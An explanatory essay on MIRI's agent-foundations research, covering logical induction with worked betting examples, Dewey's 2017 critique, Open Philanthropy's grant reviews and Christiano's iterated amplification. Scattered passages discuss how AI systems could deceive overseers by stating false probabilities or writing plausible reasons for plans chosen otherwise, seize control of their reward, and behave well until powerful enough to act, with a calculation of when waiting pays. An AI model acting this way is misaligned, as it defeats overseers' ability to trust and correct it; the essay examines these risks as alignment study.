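In a later exchange about decision theory, Bensinger added that MIRI would be happy for correct reasoning to arise in an AGI incidentally, as long as the system ended up safe and reliable and the properties relevant to alignment were not obscured.

In the discussion of Bensinger's 2018 comment, a reader called gsastry suggested that MIRI might think of an ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine. This is an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other waste, and nobody can build one. But physicists can calculate its efficiency, and no real engine working between the same two temperatures can do better:

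maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), in kelvin

Suppose an inventor announces an engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin and turns 60% of its heat into work. Thermodynamics limits such an engine to 50%, so an engineer can tell without opening it that the inventor has made a mistake.

In the July 2017 thread under Dewey's post, Soares said that AGI code needn't be proven safe, and Bensinger said that MIRI wasn't after near-certainty. Both remarks also fit the idea of a theory for judging designs, but they are weaker evidence because they concern how much certainty MIRI wanted. A team could build a system around a theory without proving anything about the code.

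In the same thread, Soares said he thought Bayesian justifications were useful in modern machine learning, where researchers defend a practical method by relating it to ideal Bayesian reasoning. He expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in much the same way.

In January 2017, Taylor described HRAD as a search for the core of good reasoning, which designers would then use to develop AI so that they would know why the system acted as it did. This suggests that the theory would be built into the system.

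Some well-informed outsiders also thought that MIRI wanted to build the theory in. In a comment on Dewey's post, Christiano described MIRI's traditional goal as breaking thought down into steps that people can describe explicitly and run on transistors, such as making a logical deduction or adjusting the probability of a hypothesis. Wei Dai, who had devised one of the decision theories that MIRI studied, thought MIRI wanted to design a base agent that could safely use any amount of computing power and safely rewrite its own code.

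These accounts differ less than they seem to. Taylor wanted the system to follow the theory partly so that people could judge it, and Bensinger's list of uses included both designing and inspecting systems. Soares, too, hoped that people who understood good reasoning would build more transparent systems. None of them said in these exchanges how closely a finished system would have to follow the theory. Rice and Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later distinguished more finely between the ways a theory might help.

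### Logical induction as a standard

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is a good test of the difference because it produced both a standard and an algorithm. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines what makes a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics reasonable, then constructs a program whose beliefs meet that definition. Soares and Taylor were two of the paper's five authors.

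The definition involves a reasoner who writes down probabilities for mathematical sentences every day, while a slower process publishes theorems. That process could be a community of mathematicians who submit proofs to a computer for checking. A good reasoner should give high probabilities to many of these theorems long before anyone proves them.

Each probability is also a price. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.30, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 30 cents each. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false.

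A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This rules out traders that win only because they have far more computing power than the reasoner.

The trader will often hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so its wealth is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that basic logic still allows, given the theorems so far. They value the trader's cash and shares under each labelling. Then:

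a trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all labellings still allowed on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader with a limit on its losses can win an unlimited amount of money by betting against the reasoner's beliefs.

The paper gives a simple example of a reasoner that fails. The reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, every share the trader buys for 50 cents is worth $1, and it can keep buying forever.

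### A far digit of pi

Pi is a more interesting case because the reasoner can't wait for the proof. Each sentence in a series has the form "this digit of pi is a 7", and the digits are so far out that nobody can compute them before the reasoner has to state a probability. The paper assumes that there is no efficient way to pick out digits that are more likely than the rest to be a 7. In the long run, then, one digit in ten is a 7 in any selection a trader could make, so the right probability is about 0.10. A system that keeps giving 0.30 is setting its probabilities too high.

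A trader can sell shares at 30 cents. When the digit isn't a 7, the trader keeps the 30 cents. When it is, the trader has to pay out $1 and so loses 70 cents. On average it makes

0.90 × $0.30 − 0.10 × $0.70 = $0.27 − $0.07 = $0.20 a share

This is the price minus the true frequency. After 1,000 sales, the trader has taken in $300, paid out about $100 and kept about $200.

The trader still has to limit its losses. If it sold a share every day, it would sell much faster than anyone could compute the digits. With 500 shares open, nobody could yet rule out that all 500 digits were 7s, which would cost the trader $350. The possible loss would grow without limit as the number of open shares grew, so the trader wouldn't count as exploiting the system.

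The trader in the paper's proof avoids this by never having more than one share open at a time. That trader buys underpriced shares, but the same method works in reverse for selling overpriced ones. Our trader sells one share, waits for someone to compute the digit, and only then sells another. If the first five digits were all 7s, it would lose $3.50. But because the frequency of 7s settles down to one in ten, its losses are limited and its winnings eventually grow without limit. The trader therefore exploits the system, so the system doesn't meet the criterion.

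The one technical restriction is that a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Ours can't jump from selling nothing to selling a whole share when the price passes 15 cents. It could start selling at 15 cents and build up to a whole share at 20, so that at 17 cents it sells 0.4 of a share. At 30 cents it still sells a whole share, so the calculation above holds. The restriction is needed because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who could switch instantly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 or above would profit at every possible price. With continuous orders, there is always some price at which the trader has no profitable trade.

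The definition refers only to the prices and the theorems, so it doesn't matter whether the 0.30 in the example came from a neural network, a logic program, or a person guessing. Traders also don't have to understand the sentences they trade in. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

Anyone could catch this mistake without logical induction by checking how often the system's 30% predictions come true. But a good reasoner can fail this kind of check. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every statement in a group is true if a certain far-off digit of pi is even, and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement 50%. But if the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, then at least 90% of the reasoner's first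 1,111 predictions at 50% came true, and it looks badly miscalibrated. Under the criterion, the reasoner did nothing wrong, because no practical trader could have predicted whether the group would be true.

The criterion also covers many kinds of mistake at once. The authors listed 17 properties people wanted in a good reasoner and designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit. They proved that versions of ten others follow, including consistency in the long run and justified trust in one's own future beliefs. This is an advantage over a list of separate tests because developers don't have to think of every mistake in advance.

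### The algorithm is far too slow

The program that meets the criterion works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, taking one more into account each day. It runs copies of each trader with different budgets and scales back any trades that could exceed those budgets. It then adds up all the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list, and treats the total as the orders of a single trader.

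Next it searches through possible prices until it finds some at which the enormous trader can make almost nothing that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. On day n, the most it can make is 2^(−n) dollars. Its total winnings therefore stay below

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1

If any single trader on the list could exploit these prices, the enormous trader could too. It can't, so none of them can.

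Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which nobody can run but which resembles many practical methods that combine several predictors. They hoped designers could make a system reliable more easily by relating its shortcuts to an ideal algorithm that is known to behave well.

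But they didn't rule out building the theory into the system. They suggested taking a small set of fast traders and using standard methods such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They wrote that whether such a program would reason well about logic was an empirical question.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, defines the standard separately from the program that meets it. Any set of prices that no efficient trader can exploit counts as a logical inductor. The paper then proves that a computable program can produce such prices. Developers could therefore accept the standard even if they had no interest in the program.

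### No finite record breaks the criterion

Developers can't apply the criterion directly to a system's track record. A system fails only if a trader wins an unlimited amount, which can't happen in a finite time. After a million sales at 30 cents, our trader has about $200,000, but the system could still meet the criterion if it corrected its prices the next day and reasoned perfectly ever after.

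Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that changing the prices on any finite number of days never affects whether a reasoner meets the criterion. A logical inductor whose probabilities were all set to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor. So no one can prove from a record of past answers, however good or bad, whether a system meets the criterion.

Developers can't get around this by setting a deadline either. "Logical Induction" proves that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in each theorem. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

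In another way, the criterion is too strict. A trained network whose weights never change might always give some theorem a probability of 0.99. Once a proof is published, a trader can buy a share every day forever and make a cent on each one, so the network fails the criterion. Few people would distrust a network because of this. The developers would also know about the failure because they know the weights are fixed, not because of anything in the network's record.

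Developers would need a finite test based on the criterion. If 0.30 were the right probability, 1,000 digits should contain 300 sevens, give or take 15 or so. If there are only about 100, the developers have overwhelming evidence that the system is wrong. That evidence comes from ordinary statistics. The theory helps them decide what to test and what counts as a mistake, but not how much evidence is enough.

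### The comparison with temporal logic

In a 2017 comment on Dewey's post, Kaj Sotala proposed a more practical model for this kind of theory. He compared HRAD to the logic that engineers use to design software in which several processes work on the same data at once. Such software is notoriously hard to get right. Suppose an account holds $100, and one process adds $10 while another adds $20. If both read the balance before either writes a new one, the account ends up with $110 or $120 instead of $130. Engineers can make each process wait its turn, but then two processes may end up waiting for each other forever.

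Temporal logic lets engineers specify exactly what should happen over time, such as "if a process wants access to a resource, it will eventually get it." They can use statements like this to plan the software and later to check whether it behaves as intended. The logic doesn't cover what the screen should look like or how to save memory. Sotala thought a mature version of HRAD might similarly give developers precise requirements and a formal model for part of an AI system. He doubted that it would be the complete description of a system that Dewey had in mind.

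This is a sensible picture of a theory that is useful without being the whole design, and it suggests a way around the problem of finite records. The word "eventually" causes the same difficulty in temporal logic as unlimited winnings do in logical induction. A process that has waited a year for access might still get it tomorrow, so no finite record of the software's behaviour can refute the statement that it eventually will. Engineers can still prove the statement by reasoning from the code. If every waiting process joins a queue that always keeps moving, each will get its turn. Garrabrant and his co-authors likewise proved that their algorithm meets the criterion by reasoning from its construction, without having to run it.

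But engineers can do this only because they wrote the code and know which parts of it are the processes and the queue. Nobody wrote the corresponding parts of a trained network, so developers would have to find out which parts, if any, function as beliefs or goals before they could reason from its construction in this way.

### Modelling and implementation

In May 2025, when Wyeth published *Modeling versus Implementation*, people still disagreed about what MIRI had intended. Wyeth wrote that he usually studies agent foundations to build abstract models of superintelligent agents and draw conclusions about safety from them. For example, he concludes from the mathematics of AIXI that a very intelligent agent that plans to maximise its reward would probably seize control of that reward by default. He also points out that AIXI differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which developers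 train a system on rewards and it later carries out the behaviour it has learned.

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using such models to predict that an alignment plan will fail. But he thinks people would need to know that the model still holds after a vast increase in intelligence before concluding that a plan will work. This seems right, so a theory can be useful for rejecting proposals well before anyone can use it to approve one.

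He contrasted his approach with that of researchers close to MIRI, who he thought mostly wanted to implement their theories one day. As he understood it, MIRI "intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory". He said Demski similarly wanted to implement a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Vanessa Kosoy, he said, wanted to implement an agent based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

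Manheim, Rice's co-author, replied that the statement about MIRI was "not just misleading, but wrong". He said that highly reliable agents were an eventual goal, much as a high-school physics student might hope to build rockets one day. The immediate aim was deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a subject clear enough to think about without contradiction. According to Manheim, MIRI's researchers didn't assume that Bayesian decision theory or glass-box agents would work, and didn't know what would. He added that only two of the routes to usefulness in their paper involved building agents.

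Manheim's account fits well with what Bensinger wrote in 2018. But an eventual goal still counts, and the first task in MIRI's 2014 agenda was to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it. Wyeth seems right about where some people hoped the research would lead, and Manheim about what they were doing at the time.

Another commenter thought that modelling and implementation were two ends of a spectrum, and described four points along it:

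- Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm that the AI system runs, perhaps even about its code.
- They prove theorems about an idealised algorithm, and the real code is close enough that they have good arguments for why the differences don't matter for safety.
- The ideal algorithm only inspired the real one, and rules of thumb do much of the work. The commenter's example was DQN, a system that uses a neural network in place of the table of values in a textbook learning method called Q-learning.
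- The model is something like AIXI, with little direct resemblance to the real system, but there is still some reason to expect the two to behave alike.

The commenter wanted researchers to get as close as possible to theorems about the real code, but thought models far from the code were still useful for demonstrating threats and comparing research agendas. Wyeth accepted this spectrum, but thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than its last two points.

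If he is right, developers will have to argue that their system resembles the model in the ways that matter. They will need evidence about the system itself, which a theorem about AIXI does not provide.

### Whether judging requires a legible system

A system is legible if people can tell from its inner workings how it reasons. The examples of the Carnot engine and the digits of pi both show that people can find some faults in a system even if it isn't legible. In the pi example, developers need only the probabilities the system states and a way to find out the answers later.

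However, a program that plays Go may give no probabilities for most of the claims its moves depend on. Dewey suggested that HRAD might help explain how systems that handle logical uncertainty, such as AlphaGo, could fail. To test this, somebody would first have to decide which numbers inside AlphaGo count as its beliefs. A system could also deceive its developers by stating sensible probabilities while acting on different ones.

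Another way to avoid looking inside a system is to make it prove its answers. A commenter under *Modeling versus Implementation* suggested letting an opaque method propose solutions, as long as each comes with a formal certificate that anyone can check, so that nobody has to trust the method. The commenter also hoped for guarantees that a whole system would do no worse than some simple safe policy, such as doing nothing, whatever the opaque part did. This works when people can state precisely what they want, but it's much less helpful for requests such as "run this company well", where no one knows what the certificate should prove.

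A further reply was that researchers could in principle prove things about a black box that satisfied certain conditions. That's true, but somebody has to show that the box satisfies them. If the conditions are about what happens in the long run, the box's past behaviour can't show that it does.

So a theory can help developers reject an opaque system with visible faults. It helps much less with the systems the 2017 argument is about, which have behaved well so far and might behave differently later. To trust one of those, developers need some reason to think it will keep behaving well, and the theory can give them one only if they know enough about how the system works to apply it. Bensinger's condition about not obscuring the relevant properties is much the same.

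Building the theory in doesn't guarantee a legible system either. A program that carried out logical induction exactly would contain a huge number of traders found by going through a list, and nobody would have written them or know what most of them did. Christiano similarly thought in 2017 that logical inductors and Solomonoff induction had reliability problems much like those of machine learning, and that MIRI would have to solve them too. He saw two plausible solutions. One was to look inside the opaque hypotheses, and the other was to work out which features make a hypothesis fail catastrophically in new situations and exclude hypotheses with those features. He expected that both would probably work for trained machine learning models as well.

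## 2017: the reply of researchers working with machine learning

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he agreed that advanced AI is likely to have a huge impact, that people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that developers need to be able to describe what an advanced system is doing in a way that makes them confident it will be aligned. Without such a description, he wrote, "we should be very worried" that the system will cause a catastrophe.

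MIRI thought that description would have to start with a theory of good reasoning. Dewey doubted that HRAD would produce a description that fits real systems, and he thought developers could probably get their confidence in another way.

### Fitting the theory to real systems

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. Researchers would choose the axioms because they, or their consequences, seem desirable in themselves. One simple axiom is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water.

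Dewey's first objection was that he knew of nobody who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict its problems, explain them, fix them or design around them. AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to what HRAD researchers were looking for, and by 2017 AIXI was 17 years old and Solomonoff induction more than 50. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but MIRI was claiming much more.

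Dewey allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough to apply these descriptions to existing systems, and he thought the results of such an attempt would be the most likely thing to make him more optimistic. Soares found the objection reasonable in general, but thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. His better examples, such as Shannon's work on chess, show that theory can help people build a system, but not that it can help them find what is wrong with a system produced by training.

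Dewey also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the best AI systems of the time to a complete set of axioms. A recurrent neural network, for example, reads a sequence one item at a time, updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and predicts the next item. Dewey granted that someone might in theory describe such a network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that this would help anyone understand how it works or how it might fail. If the network made strange predictions about dates in an unusual format, its developers would want to know whether it had seen too few examples in training or its memory had lost the start of the sequence. They could not find this out just from knowing that the network approximates Solomonoff induction badly in such cases.

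One reader of the post, Eli, was more hopeful. He guessed that a finished theory would be general enough to give meaningful insight into early advanced systems even if HRAD had not influenced their design. He compared it to Pearl's work on causality, which he thought gives a little insight into what neural networks are doing.

Developers would have to apply HRAD's results through approximations, and Dewey also worried that these might require too much computation or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He said he hadn't gathered evidence on this. Logical induction shows how an approximation could lose such a property. The algorithm's guarantee covers every efficient trader because the algorithm eventually takes all of them into account. A fast version that considered only a thousand traders would be safe from those thousand, but some other trader might still win an unlimited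 amount from it.

Soares had already answered similar complaints from Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. One reviewer pointed out that an algorithm that works through all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of induction couldn't be computed at all, so he counted a computable one as progress, however slow.

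Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics (rules of thumb), which would make paradoxes about proof irrelevant to them. Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. His answer is a good reason to study how ideal reasoners fail, but it doesn't address Dewey's worry, because an ideal reasoner can work perfectly even if every approximation that is practical to run fails.

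### The 2016 review

Dewey's remaining objection was that few AI researchers strongly advocated HRAD, even among thoughtful ones who cared about the risks. His most systematic evidence was a review Open Philanthropy did in 2016 while deciding how much money to give MIRI.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff. All five belonged to HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

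Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It also used four technical advisors who worked on machine learning: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the advisors reviewed each of the first four papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and everyone involved in the decision met for a day to compare impressions.

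The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

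The advisors generally didn't think that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the research.

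The reviewers' opinion of MIRI's progress is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Suppose a poor review had a 90% chance if MIRI had made little progress and a 70% chance if it had made a lot. Then a poor review would shift the odds towards little progress by a factor of only 90/70, or about 1.3. MIRI had an interest in making this prediction, but Open Philanthropy also admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

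MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but defended two of the papers as steps towards logical induction, which it considered a more significant result. One outside reviewer had been enthusiastic about the general area and called MIRI's researchers smart, but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately picked questions that fit badly with established methods. He hoped that some deep problems were simply unsuited to the usual ways of thinking rather than especially hard. If he was right, even MIRI's best work would have few admirers at first, though the same would be true of bad work on unusual questions.

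Dewey thought MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia explained some of the lack of interest. But the reviewers had described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. If researchers were ignoring MIRI for social reasons, he would have expected them to ignore these topics too.

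MIRI's decision theory gave Dewey a reason for caution. He was pretty sure that it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously studied it thought so. Yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't say the same about HRAD as a whole because he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied it closely and been impressed.

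Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy found one such expert. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* reports a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. Its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This weakens the objection about advocates, though one researcher's enthusiasm for logical induction doesn't show that developers could apply it to a neural network.

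### Dewey's credences

Dewey put rough numbers on his views:

- He gave 25%, with a question mark, to HRAD being applicable to advanced AI systems.
- He gave about 20% to a mature HRAD significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time anyone can build advanced AI, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work.
- He gave about 10% to a mature HRAD being very helpful once he took other alignment work into account. This was the number he thought should guide decisions.
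- He gave 75%, also with a question mark, to other research looking more promising than HRAD. He had in mind especially learning to reason from humans, which means training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the systems of 2017, so that figure should fall as it becomes more likely that powerful AI will be built with familiar methods. None of the four numbers is the probability that developers can judge a learned system without a theory of good reasoning. The 75% comes closest, but a method more promising than HRAD could still fail.

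Dewey thought it would be a mistake to go as low as 1%, because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and some of them were much more optimistic than he was. Eli argued that everyone available should work on a topic if it has even a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe. Dewey wanted to support at least some HRAD, partly because other funders would probably neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size, and that other safety research would do more to bring machine learning researchers into the field.

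### Learning to reason from humans

Developers usually train a system to earn reward, imitate someone or predict something, and its way of making decisions emerges as a by-product. Dewey proposed training the reasoning itself. People would demonstrate how to think through a problem, or say whether they approve of how the system did it, and training would make the system more likely to reason in the ways they demonstrated or approved.

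Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to shorten its waiting list. A system trained only to shorten the list might learn to make booking so difficult that patients give up. A system trained to reason as people do would have to reach that policy through a step such as "we should make more patients give up", which the staff would reject.

Dewey's argument is a general version of this. If a system reasons in ways that people approve of, it can reach a very harmful decision only through steps that they endorse. People don't usually search for strange, extreme solutions that technically satisfy an objective, so a system that reasons as they do won't search for them either.

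The approved steps can include the parts of probability theory and decision theory that people already understand, as well as rules of thumb and sanity checks for situations where people don't know which theory is right. Developers could therefore use the theory they have without waiting for a complete one.

This directly answers Taylor, who found it hard to imagine how developers could trust a system without an idealised algorithm to explain it. Developers could say that the system made a decision because it followed steps that people approve of. But that explanation works only if those steps produced the decision. A system could learn to write respectable reasons for a plan it chose in some other way, and the hospital's staff would see only the reasons. Dewey's argument depends on developers becoming confident about how the system reasons, which MIRI doubted they could do.

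The approach has a second safeguard. Dewey wanted a system to act more cautiously and check with people more often when:

- the situation is unfamiliar
- it has little confidence that people would approve of its reasoning
- it has little confidence in its predictions of what will happen
- the action could do significant harm.

The hospital's system might reorder bandages by itself but ask before closing a ward. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had suggested something similar in 2016, pointing out that a system could miss whole classes of pattern and still be perfectly safe if it was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. Safety might therefore require much less than the near-perfect reasoning MIRI was studying. But developers measure calibration on the cases they have, and the system most needs to be cautious in cases unlike those.

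Dewey thought every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of proof. Each needs a basic explanation of why a system with a given design should be aligned, then theory and experiments showing that the actual system fits the explanation. He thought a successful HRAD would probably let developers make more of this case with formal arguments, but he saw this as a trade-off between approaches rather than a difference in kind.

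He also listed reasons for doubt. People had done very little work on learned reasoning, and aligning a superhuman system this way might be much harder than aligning one with formally specified rules. Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty or a benign universal prior, might be needed to make the learning reliable.

### Roughly right models of human wishes

Dewey would have been much more sceptical if a system had to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quoted Christiano's argument that it doesn't, because even a system with a very vague understanding of people can guess that they don't want it to kill them, wouldn't do so themselves and wouldn't approve.

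Christiano imagined the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one surrounded by a massive crater of others that are good enough. He argued that "we just need to land in the crater," because a system that starts anywhere in it understands enough to ask people what they want and not to manipulate them, even though it has some wrong ideas about their preferences. Their answers then gradually lead it to the right interpretation.

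For example, the hospital's system might believe that the director cares about waiting times but not about the nurses' hours. It will soon discover its mistake if it asks before changing the nurses' shifts. But if it has also wrongly concluded that the director doesn't want questions, nobody will correct either mistake. So Christiano's argument works for errors that leave the system willing to ask and listen, but it doesn't show that training will produce only such errors.

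Yudkowsky objected to this sort of optimism. In a comment on Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment, Christiano reported that Yudkowsky was worried about the generalisations a system would form when it learned to predict people.

A reader of Dewey's post asked whether any powerful AI system would need a good model of human preferences anyway. Dewey thought such systems were extremely likely to be able to form one. He expected the main difficulties to be getting a system to act on the model and making its learning reliable from the start. In most tasks, developers can accept early mistakes if the system improves, but early mistakes about what people want could do much more harm. Christiano's crater is about how accurate the model must be, so it doesn't show whether the system will act on it.

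### Would early failures reveal the need for theory?

Dewey also argued for starting without the theory because, if the lack of it exposes developers to many unknown problems, some of these will probably appear in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers thinking about alignment could then notice the pattern and turn to HRAD. He didn't think this was guaranteed. The early failures might be too rare, come too late or have no clear connection to HRAD, and he was fairly sure some failures wouldn't show up early at all. As one commenter pointed out, a misaligned system may behave well until it is powerful enough to do without people.

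Another commenter replied that this assumes the system expects to win eventually. If it has many competitors and its chances are getting worse, it may do better to act early and risk exposure. A third pointed out that the size of the prize matters too. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining a decisive advantage later, but the reward for doing so is 100 billion times what it could get by acting now. In expectation, waiting is worth

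(1 ÷ 1 billion) × 100 billion = 100

times as much as acting now. A system that simply maximises its expected reward would wait.

Early failures can show developers that a method is bad, but the absence of failures is poor evidence that it is good. Commenters also disagreed about how much time developers would have to learn from failures. One thought HRAD would be more valuable if AI became powerful suddenly, because developers would have to get the fundamentals right at the first attempt, whereas gradual progress would let them try several methods and see which worked. Dewey didn't accept that HRAD was the more principled choice even in the sudden case. He thought the approaches differed in which behaviour developers specify by hand and which they let the system learn, and he worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would add to the risk.

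### Iterated amplification

Human approval is of little use when people can't understand what they are approving. A commenter raised a related worry, that a system trained on human approval might never get beyond human limits. Christiano's answer was iterated amplification, his plan to train ever stronger systems by breaking hard judgements into steps that people can check with help from AI. It works like this:

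1. A person spends an hour on a task, and developers train a system to do the same task in milliseconds.
2. The person takes on a harder task with many copies of that system as assistants. They divide the task into parts, give the parts to the assistants and combine the answers. Christiano calls this "capability amplification".
3. Developers train a new system to do quickly what the person and the assistants did together.
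4. The new system supplies the assistants for the next round.

The amount of thinking behind each answer can grow very fast. Suppose the person always works for an hour and asks the assistants ten questions. Let W(k) be the hours of human-style thought that the system trained in round k can reproduce. If training works perfectly, then

W(1) = 1 and W(k + 1) = 1 + 10 × W(k)

This gives 1 hour, then 11, 111 and 1,111. After seven rounds it gives 1,111,111 hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work, though nobody has spent more than an hour on any one question.

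Suppose a city has to decide whether a proposed dam is safe. An official asks one assistant whether the rock can bear the weight, another how much water the worst likely flood would bring, and a third what would happen downstream if the dam broke. Each assistant can split its question into smaller ones. The official has to judge whether the three questions cover what matters and whether the answers support the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the answer about the rock can look at the smaller questions behind it.

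The method only requires people to recognise a good step when they see one, not to define good reasoning in general. Mathematicians similarly checked each other's proofs for centuries before logicians worked out a formal theory of proof. If the method works, people can judge a decision that is far too complicated for any of them to make alone, without needing MIRI's theory.

This depends on whether people can break hard judgements into small ones, which Christiano had not shown. An experienced engineer may feel that a design is wrong without being able to say which question would reveal the fault. The training in steps 1 and 3 also has to preserve what was good about the reasoning. The new system is still learned, so developers who see only its answers face MIRI's original problem again.

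David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who commented on Dewey's post, suspected that it would be difficult to stop errors from compounding. To see why, suppose an answer depends on 1,111 hour-long pieces of work, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,111 ≈ 67%

Assistants could check each other's work, which would help a lot if their errors were independent, but copies of one trained system are likely to share blind spots.

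Krueger had another doubt, which applies to any system that learns to reason from humans. People may be fairly safe because they have limited computing power and data, not because their way of thinking is safe. If so, a system that reasoned just as people do could become dangerous when it did much more reasoning.

### Problems that both approaches share

Christiano thought most of the problems with his plan would also appear in MIRI's, including the reliability problems that idealised induction shares with machine learning. A hypothesis can predict well for a long time and then fail catastrophically, whether gradient descent found it in a neural network or an idealised reasoner found it in a list of programs. Christiano believed that Yudkowsky had long understood this, but that people at MIRI rarely discussed it because they had so many other problems to deal with.

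Two of the remedies Christiano thought promising came from machine learning. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. Developers can also train several systems and act only when all agree. He thought both ideas could also be applied to MIRI's idealised reasoners. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on difficulties common to machine learning and MIRI's approach, and spend less time on topics such as decision theory and self-reference.

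Wei Dai, by contrast, thought the faults of Solomonoff induction showed that it was probably the wrong ideal, and that researchers should look for a better one instead of patching it. He compared this to decision theory, where he preferred replacing the standard causal theory to adding a rule for each case where it goes wrong. A better ideal would be valuable, but logical induction suggests that one without the reliability problem may be hard to find. It was MIRI's best new ideal, and by Christiano's account it still had that problem.

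The two men also disagreed about how amplification relates to HRAD. Christiano pointed out that MIRI also had to break thinking into steps, but ones that transistors, rather than people, could carry out. A person can do more in one step than a transistor, so he thought his task was formally easier, and that anyone who solved MIRI's problem would have solved his. He acknowledged that MIRI's researchers would have more reason to trust their result, because they would have to work out every step in advance.

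Dai didn't see how a solution to MIRI's problem would help the person in Christiano's plan. The solution might be for an agent to search through all its options and pick the one with the highest score on its utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. A person without a utility function can't do that.

### Scrutiny and competitiveness

Dai thought Christiano's approach was one of the most promising available, but that it was much too early to cite it as a reason to value MIRI's work less. He estimated that it had received at least ten times less online discussion than MIRI's approach, so it might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms, so each critic might know of one objection and think it manageable without realising how many others there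 were.

Dai also noticed that Christiano himself had become less confident about parts of the plan during 2016. Dai pointed out that Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors all either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Christiano, an advisor on the MIRI grant, had also written the main alternative.

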